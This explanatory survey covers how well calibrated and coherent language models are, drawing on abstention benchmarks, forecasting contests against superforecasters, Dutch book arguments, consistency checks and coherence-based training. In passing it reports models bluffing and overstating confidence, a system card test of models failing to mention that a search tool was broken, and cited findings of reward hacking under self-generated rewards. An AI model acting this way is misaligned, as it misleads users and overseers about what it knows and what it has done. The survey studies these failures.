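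## How accurate and well calibrated are current language models?

A few examples of bluffing, like DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays, don't show how often a model bluffs or whether it is less confident when it does. To find out, researchers need a large set of questions with known answers and a way to measure the model's credence. They can use token probabilities, stated confidence, sampling or abstention, and the same model can look well calibrated by one method and poorly calibrated by another. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the method and the questions used.

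### Calibration before and after post-training

The first encouraging results came from token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects when the questions were in the right format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

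OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. After pretraining, the model's probabilities for the answer letters had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the error was 0.074. The model's knowledge had hardly changed, since it averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before post-training and 74.0% after.

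A likely reason is that the two stages have different objectives. Pretraining minimizes the logarithmic score, which pulls token probabilities towards frequencies. GPT-4's post-training rewarded responses that human raters preferred, and raters don't see the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human preferences. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without adding knowledge, so they must still have been higher for answers that were more likely to be correct. Calibration error had risen, but much of the resolution, another component of Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, remained.

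In later studies, how well calibrated models appeared depended on how their confidence was measured. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude, to state their confidence on questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. The stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error. But when Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced the SimpleQA questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, they found that models consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked each question 100 times and used how often an answer recurred as a measure of confidence. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was well calibrated, because the frequency of its answers roughly matched their accuracy.

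The effect of post-training also depends on what it rewards, as Damani and colleagues showed with a Brier penalty. The GPT-4 result covers only one training method and one way of reading credences, so it doesn't show that post-training must harm calibration.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

The most informative public figures on the newest models concern abstention. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test made up of factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and a refusal counts as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the proportion of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully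 right.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers. The other shares in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the scores the company lists.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
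| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Claude gives more correct answers than Gemini, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one rather than abstaining. Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Claude leads by nine points, and the two are level when the penalty is about half a point per error. At 3 points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, the same responses would earn Gemini about 45 points per hundred questions and Claude about 2. Claude might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

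When Gemini answers a question, it is right about 93% of the time. If it were declining questions at random, it could answer all of them and still be right about 93% of the time, but no model in the test gets more than 68% right overall. Gemini must therefore be fairly good at picking out the questions it would get wrong, which is evidence of resolution.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, because a program that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 1%.

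Scores on *AA-Omniscience* have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at that point, at 57%, but a net score of only 20, because it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and seldom declined to answer. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44.

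Astra's record also shows that factual recall can lag far behind reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. In the same month, Astra answered at most about 65% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. A model can reason its way to a proof and check the steps, but it can't use reasoning to recover an arbitrary fact it never learned.

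OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. It measures how often the new response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The comparison may also be biased in Astra's favor, because if Sol made some of the flagged errors, those conversations were selected for Sol's mistakes.

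A second test in the system card gives the model a task that needs a web search when the search tool isn't working, and checks whether the model reports this in its final message. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. Astra's lower rate is a gain in honesty about what the model has done, but it reveals little about calibration, because the model can detect that no search took place.

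Figures that developers publish themselves warrant some caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed some of Astra's published scores, and that its announcement listed the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

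### Against skilled human forecasters

Forecasting tests measure stated credences, the probabilities a system gives when asked, and grade them with strictly proper scores. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "market" questions taken from prediction platforms, and half from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics.

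In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017, about a year of progress at the current pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. The institute adjusts these scores for question difficulty because the humans and the newest models answered different questions.

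In March 2026, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains, ForecastBench switched to a "Brier Index", on which higher is better. The conversion is

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100,

so someone who always says 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, gets 50, and perfect foresight gets 100. In July 2026, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by a company with a system in the contest, listed superforecasters at 69.3 and its own model at 67.7. Those correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

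That month the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 doesn't show that a system is as accurate as superforecasters, and is even weak evidence of a difference. The comparison also relied on statistical extrapolation, because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

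The Metaculus forecasting platform makes a more direct comparison, in which both sides answer the same questions in the same season. The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it),

which is the difference between two logarithmic scores. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the organizers combine the ten best bots into one team and ten professional forecasters into another, and hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the record up to December. The last column below converts each score into the shortfall in the probability that the bots gave to what happened, as a geometric average.

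| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' leads in the last two seasons are well within the range of chance. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual professionals still do well, and four of the ten beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Luck matters a good deal in contests of this size. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an analysis in which a forecaster with substantial noise added to its predictions beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. The first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup,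 an open contest with hundreds of entrants, is therefore weak evidence of skill (reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times, September 2026). The six seasons of team results are better evidence, and they suggest near parity.

According to *The Copier Line*, the prompts for ForecastBench's market questions include the current market price, so a system can match the market's accuracy by repeating that price. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions carry as much total weight as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examined 25 rounds of the benchmark and found that leading models added almost nothing to the price, while superforecasters added far more in the one round for which their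 forecasts were available. One round is thin evidence about the superforecasters, and the analysis came out a month before Cassi's system passed them on market questions. There is also a little evidence that AI forecasts can improve on market prices. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, but a few months of gains could easily be luck.

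A single Brier or logarithmic score doesn't show how much of a bot's success is calibration and how much is resolution, but the methods of successful bots give some indication. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning builders average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and impose a minimum and maximum probability. Under a logarithmic score, these limits reduce the penalty for confident errors. A forecast of 99.9% that turns out wrong receives a penalty of 6.9, compared with 3.5 for a forecast capped at 97%. When the forecast is right, the cap adds only 0.03 to the penalty.

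Much of these systems' calibration may therefore come from a few lines of code wrapped around the model. Resolution depends on information, and Metaculus found that winners used an average of 1.7 distinct research sources and the others 1.0. These are only correlations, and in the spring survey of bot builders, none of the 33 features was statistically significant once the analysts corrected for the number of tests. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, says the best agents are now close to skilled humans but are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

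### The same tone for every answer

Forecasting bots give a number because they are prompted for one, but ordinary chatbots mostly answer in sentences, and users judge their confidence by the wording. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) measured how closely this wording matches what they call internal certainty in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*.

The study used 12,800 political statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked. GPT-4 judged whether each statement was true, explained its verdict and gave an uncertainty score. The researchers converted these scores into probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to cases with known answers. The "internal certainty" is therefore an estimate based on GPT-4's scores and its accuracy on those cases, not a measurement of its activations.

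To measure assertiveness, 14 people rated 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, scientific writing and arguments by a language model. On average, each person's ratings had a correlation of about 0.7 with the group's mean. The team then trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings, with less than half the squared error of earlier methods, and used it to score the explanations. Its scores agreed closely with how assertive other readers found the text. But readers' impressions correlated only weakly with the model's internal certainty, and the automatic scores correlated with it even more weakly. When certainty was low, the explanations were markedly too assertive.

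The models date from 2024, and fact-checking politicians may lead them to use firmer language than other tasks do. Still, a calibration score would miss the fault found here. If a model's wording barely varies with its certainty, readers can't use the wording to tell its strong answers from its weak ones, even when its numerical confidence is well calibrated.

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that even a perfectly calibrated model can mislead users if its replies don't express its uncertainty. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its calibration error is 0, but that error is calculated from confidence levels the user never sees. If every reply reads "The answer is X", anyone who takes the replies at face value will be wrong 30% of the time.

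Users can learn from experience how far to trust the model, but this solves only part of the problem. Suppose the model answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, then answers 50 easier ones with 96% confidence and gets 48 right, all in the same flat tone. A user who has noticed that 83 of the 100 answers were right can give each one 83% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.141. A user who saw the model's confidence levels and adopted them would get a better score of 0.124. The difference of 0.017 is resolution lost because the model's wording didn't show which answers it was more confident in.

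DeVilling recommends plain assertion above 90% confidence, a qualified answer between 60% and 80%, and an open admission of doubt below 60%. Verbal labels are less precise than numbers, and Ghafouri and colleagues review research that found people translate phrases such as "there is a possibility" into different probabilities depending on the context and their expertise. Still, three recognizable tones would preserve much of the information about confidence that a single tone loses. DeVilling blames the uniform tone on training with human ratings, because raters tend to prefer complete, confident replies. This explanation is plausible, but DeVilling supports it with earlier studies and examples rather than a new experiment.

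### Beyond the answer key

Test results can mislead if a model has already seen the questions. Artificial Analysis can check for this because it publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower, so memorized questions don't seem to be inflating the results. Forecasting avoids the problem more thoroughly because, as Metaculus (2026) points out, nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet. This protection disappears when developers test a model on past events, because its training text may include the outcomes.

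The same model can score differently when a test's questions change. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. Rankings also vary by subject. In April, the top models in the test's six areas came from three laboratories. Forecasting results vary by question type as well. In the spring tournament, the bot team trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.5 on numerical ones, though the samples were small. A hospital or law firm learns little from an overall average if its own questions are harder than the test's or come from a different field.

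Every measurement so far also requires known answers. The ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term, according to Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells human superforecasts. Forecasts about events twenty years away can't be graded until then. Conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, are even harder to grade, because if a city never changes its police funding, nobody will find out whether the forecast for that case was right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and that new measurements are still months away.

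## Must an AI's credences be coherent?

We can't score a forecast about the effects of a policy that no city adopts, but we can check whether it is consistent with the system's other forecasts. If a system gives a 70% chance that crime will fall and a 50% chance that it won't, we can tell that something is wrong before any crime figures come in, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Coherence checks don't require known outcomes, so we can use them on questions where scoring rules don't apply. But it isn't obvious why credences have to be coherent, or how much a coherent system can still get wrong.

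### Consistent beliefs, coherent credences

A set of full beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. A person can meet either standard and fail the other. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, a person can coherently have a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose and a credence of 1 that some ticket will win. But if they fully believe everything to which they give a credence above 0.99, they have 1,001 full beliefs that can't all be true. A person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, but by the same threshold they fully believe neither, so their full beliefs about rain don't conflict.

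Both standards restrict combinations of opinions without settling any single opinion. Phillips (2015) points out in *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements* that a norm against believing both a claim and its negation doesn't tell anyone which of the two to give up. The person with 0.6 and 0.6 could likewise become coherent by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5 and 0.5.

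### The Dutch book argument

The oldest argument for coherence uses bets. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains. If they also have a credence of 0.6 in no rain, they should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it stays dry. They would then pay 1.20 for two tickets that together return 1, and lose 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy the two tickets from them for 0.80 and collect 1.

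Anyone with incoherent credences can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, imagine someone who is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land on Mars. This person will accept $45 now in exchange for paying $100 if the rover launches, and will pay $55 for a bet that returns $100 if it lands. The rover can't land without launching, so they lose $10 if it lands or never launches, and $110 if it launches and crashes.

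If a person's credences are coherent, no package of bets at prices they consider fair can lose in every possible case. By their credences, each bet has an expected value of zero, so the package does too. A package that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

The argument assumes that someone will buy or sell a ticket at the price set by their credence, and that this price doesn't depend on which tickets they already hold. People would often refuse the second rain ticket once they saw that buying both guaranteed a loss. The argument is more convincing as a diagnosis of inconsistency than as a warning about bookmakers, because this person values the two rain tickets at 1.20 when they come separately, though together they are worth exactly 1.

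Bas van Fraassen used an argument of this kind in 1984 to support his principle of Reflection, but later stopped relying on it. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he objects that such arguments rest on a model of decision that may be too simple to apply widely. He also objects that a discussion of opinion shouldn't have to deal with the problems of decision theory. He still thinks bets are useful for finding and dramatizing a fault. Joyce's accuracy argument reaches the same conclusion about coherence without using bets.

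Whether credences must cohere may also depend on whose they are. Easwaran and Stern retell a story by the philosopher David Christensen, who is 25% confident of rain while his wife is 50% confident. A bookmaker makes one bet with each of them, at odds each considers fair, and takes $1 from the couple whether or not it rains. Christensen sees nothing irrational in a married couple disagreeing about the weather. Easwaran and Stern reply that parties are under pressure to cohere when they share a goal and can coordinate their actions towards it. That seems the right way to think about a language model that answers in thousands of separate conversations. Contradictions among its answers cost a company money if the company acts on all of them, but many of the differences are harmless if the answers go to strangers who supplied different evidence.

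### Why coherence is both too easy and too hard

A system can be coherent and still badly wrong. If it is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, certain that Canberra isn't, and equally certain of everything that follows from these claims, no one can make a Dutch book against it. A system that knows nothing about whether it will rain can also be coherent on that question, since credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain add up to 1.

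Full coherence, however, is out of reach. Ten yes-or-no claims allow 1,024 combinations of truth and falsehood, and 300 claims allow more than 10⁹⁰. Hofweber and colleagues note that testing a set of logical statements for consistency is an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check whether a given combination makes every statement true, but no known method can always quickly find such a combination or show that none exists. Checking credences for coherence is at least as hard, because credences of 1 in a set of claims are coherent only if the claims can all be true together.

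The axioms also require a credence of 1 in whatever must be true. On the usual reading this includes every theorem of mathematics, so a fully coherent agent would be logically omniscient, meaning it would already know every consequence of everything it believed. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π can sensibly give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1. Those credences add up to 1, but they are incoherent because the axioms require 1 for the right digit and 0 for the rest. A more workable standard requires coherence only among claims whose logical connections the system has worked out. Under that standard, a system may have to change its credences when it learns a new proof, even if it has learned nothing about the world.

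If coherence matters only because it serves truth, one might expect it to give way when incoherence would serve truth better. Phillips imagines a mad scientist who offers someone a drug that greatly improves their powers of deduction, but only if a brain scan shows that they believe both that seven is prime and that it isn't. Accepting this one contradiction would lead them to many new truths. Phillips thinks such cases rely on contentious assumptions about which states of mind count as available options, and that with better assumptions the conflict between coherence and truth may disappear. Machines face a more ordinary version of the conflict, though, because computing time spent looking for contradictions can't be spent reading more evidence, and past some point the reading will improve accuracy more.

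### Measuring partial incoherence

Since no real system is perfectly coherent, it helps to measure how incoherent a system is. One measure is the distance from its credences to the nearest coherent ones. If a system has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Another measure is the profit a bookmaker can guarantee by betting against the system at odds set by its credences.

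Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a version of the second measure. They treat a system's credences as prices in a market that pays traders by the logarithmic score, so a trader who moves the price of a true claim from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p. If a system gives a claim a credence of p and its negation a credence of q, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee is

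−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, this is 0.04. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the total logarithmic penalty by the same amount whether or not it rains, so the guaranteed profit equals the guaranteed gain in accuracy. The same departure from a total of 1 scores higher when a credence is near 0 or 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 miss 1 by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057.

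Reducing incoherence doesn't always improve accuracy, because the effect depends on how the credences change. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the summed squared error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 is just as coherent, but if it rains, the error rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Even the first change is only guaranteed to reduce the total error. If it rains, the credence in no rain becomes more accurate, but the credence in rain becomes less accurate.

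### How coherent are language models?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked separately for the probability of each event and of various combinations, then put the answers into sums that should equal zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
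P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' errors resembled those of people. Sums with as many positive as negative terms came out near zero on average, while sums with extra positive terms came out too high. A pull towards one half in every answer would produce this pattern. If a model turns an underlying probability θ into 0.8θ + 0.1, for example, the added tenths cancel in the first kind of sum but not in the second. Zhu and Griffiths suspect that the pull reflects a prior that the model combines with its information, though an explanation based on random noise fits their data about as well. The larger model in each family was less incoherent than the smaller one.

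Paleka and colleagues then asked whether incoherence predicts bad forecasts. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, built logically related questions from them, and asked a model each question separately. They counted a violation if it was at least as serious as giving a claim and its negation credences of 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini violated each rule on the market questions, and how strongly violations correlated with worse Brier scores across the models tested. The last column, worked out from the rules, shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass.

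| Check | Requirement | o1-mini violations | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of P get the same credence | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, Q gets at least as much as P | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
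| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| And | "P and Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| Or | "P or Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
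| Double conditional | the same rule for a chain of three claims | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |

A forecaster with no information passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the two conditional checks, which also track accuracy best on both sets of questions. This makes sense, since a system can hardly keep its conditional probabilities consistent across many questions without some model of how the events depend on each other.

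Coherence may predict accuracy largely because better models are better at most things. All ten checks together correlate with the Brier score at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. But error rates on the college-level part of the exam collection MMLU, which has nothing to do with forecasting, correlate with it at 0.55 and 0.38.

A more direct test is to make a forecaster more coherent and see if its forecasts improve. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its answer with the one a trader would have moved it to. This made the forecasts more coherent on the rule the program enforced, but didn't reliably improve their coherence on other rules or their accuracy. That result is consistent with the theorem about accuracy. If the model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the program lowers the claim's probability to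 about 0.45. The total error over both falls, but if the claim turns out true, its forecast gets worse, and that is the only one graded.

The best models have since become much more coherent, at least on the simpler rules. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 50 English test items, and the worst did so 10% of the time. But all five had error rates between 28% and 33% on items where the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity changes. Avoiding the conjunction error is therefore weak evidence that a model is coherent in general.

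Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set seven recent models a harder task, in which they had to work through something the text never states. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and a model has to judge from their records which are which. The probability that the plant closes is 0.307. One can also reach it by way of the probability that a certain newspaper is careful:

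0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked a model for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared its direct answer with the answer its other numbers implied. The gaps below are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The third column removes the part of the gap that comes from wording, using repeated questions in three wordings. The second and third columns are averaged differently, so figures are comparable only within a column.

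| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The average gap for the two most coherent models is less than two percentage points. GLM and Gemini have equal average gaps for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording, so averaging several of them would help. Gemini's contradictions largely remain when the questions are reworded, and asking again doesn't remove them. Longer reasoning didn't help either, since the two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens.

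Within every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this is automatic, because if two answers to one question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning of error where nobody knows the answer. It doesn't show which answer to trust, since the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases. Even where the gap was 0.1 or less, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, although part of that error comes from items that described probabilities in words like "usually".

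How coherent a model appears also depends on how its credences are measured. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared credences in statements and their negations, which should sum to 1. For Jev, a decision model, the sum was off by 0.14 when the model was unsure and by 0.02 when it was most confident. For Qwen3.8-27B, whose credences came from the probability of its first token, the sum was off by about 0.3 however confident the model was. Researchers who read beliefs from activations almost never find exact coherence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model met all four required inequalities in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject.

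### Do the norms of coherence apply to a language model?

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish systems that break the norms of rationality from systems to which the norms don't apply, such as a toaster, which has no coherent credences but which nobody would call irrational. They put a model that has only gone through pretraining in the second group. Its task is to match its training text, which contradicts itself because its writers disagree. Such a model might be performing this task perfectly even if it gave both a claim and its negation more than 50%. People are in a different position because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

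Training a model to be truthful changes this, because contradictory states can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms, which the accuracy argument supports, apply to a chatbot trained to be truthful but not to the raw model it came from.

The chatbot is still built on the raw model, so its failures are hard to interpret. If it contradicts itself, it may have failed to be rational or learned contradictory text too well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these explanations by training models on artificial text whose coherence researchers control. They report early results in which a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text.

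Disagreement among writers doesn't by itself produce incoherent credences. Suppose one critic ranks three films A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two critics prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that matched these frequencies would have a credence of 2/3 in each comparison. These credences are coherent because they follow from giving each critic's ranking a probability of 1/3. The model would contradict itself only if it fully believed all three majority preferences. Incoherent credences need a further cause, such as the model drawing on different groups of writers when asked about a claim and when asked about its negation.

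Training on consistent text doesn't guarantee coherent credences either. In an early study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small language models from scratch on consistent texts in an artificial language that can only express which of two objects ranks higher. The models' credences were still incoherent, so some incoherence comes from how a model learns rather than from inconsistencies in its training text. The models became steadily more coherent when they trained further on texts they had written themselves. The models and the language were tiny, so the result is a poor guide to today's systems, but it raised the possibility of using coherence to train a model.

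Whether a model is obliged to have coherent credences matters little to the people who use its probabilities. A hospital that uses a raw model's probabilities wants them to be accurate, and if they are incoherent, some other set of probabilities would have been more accurate whatever happened.

### Coherence as a training signal

Developers want to train models on questions that no person can answer reliably, and there coherence is one of the few signals available. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label statements as true or false without any answer key. Their program looks for the set of labels with the highest score on

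α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions).

The first part of the score rewards labels that follow a single idea the model has already learned. The second prevents trivial solutions, such as labeling everything true. The program starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. Models trained on the resulting labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones, with 77.0% against 78.1% on checking solutions to mathematics problems and 90.9% against 92.0% on common misconceptions.

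These results depended mostly on the model's existing grasp of the concept, and less on logical consistency. An older method, which looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite values, reached only 67% and 63% on the same two tasks. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, results on common misconceptions got only moderately worse, but when comparing the quality of chatbot replies, the search nearly always gave every item the same label. They also tested the method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than chance, since the model had no reason to connect the sun with good poetry.

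The method therefore finds an idea that organizes the statements well, but that idea may not be truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods on political statements with two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method sorted the statements more by leaning than by accuracy. Sorting statements by whether they lean left is as consistent as sorting them by whether they are true, so checking for contradictions cannot distinguish the two. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics, although the value judgements had no correct label.

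Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with itself carries a similar risk. The model answers a question many times, and answers that match the most common one earn a reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the answer the model already gives most often goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on those 70 and 20% of the time on the other 30, so its accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But it then agrees with itself completely on every question, so anyone who uses agreement to measure confidence will find it fully confident in its 30 wrong answers too.

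In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a Qwen model trained in this way on competition mathematics became consistent in its answers far sooner than one trained on correct answers, without a matching rise in accuracy. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics and science in pretraining, could improve on self-generated rewards in those subjects, while Llama models without that background could not. The paper also cites earlier work in which long training on such rewards led to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task well, and to a collapse in performance. Encouraging varied answers is only a partial remedy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it can stop the right answer from disappearing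 but can't make it more likely than a wrong answer the model favours.

Wrong votes don't always do lasting damage. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the reward share a common component across the questions in a batch. If they don't, mistakes on different questions may largely cancel as the model's weights change. A widespread misconception is the worst case because it pushes many answers in the same wrong direction.

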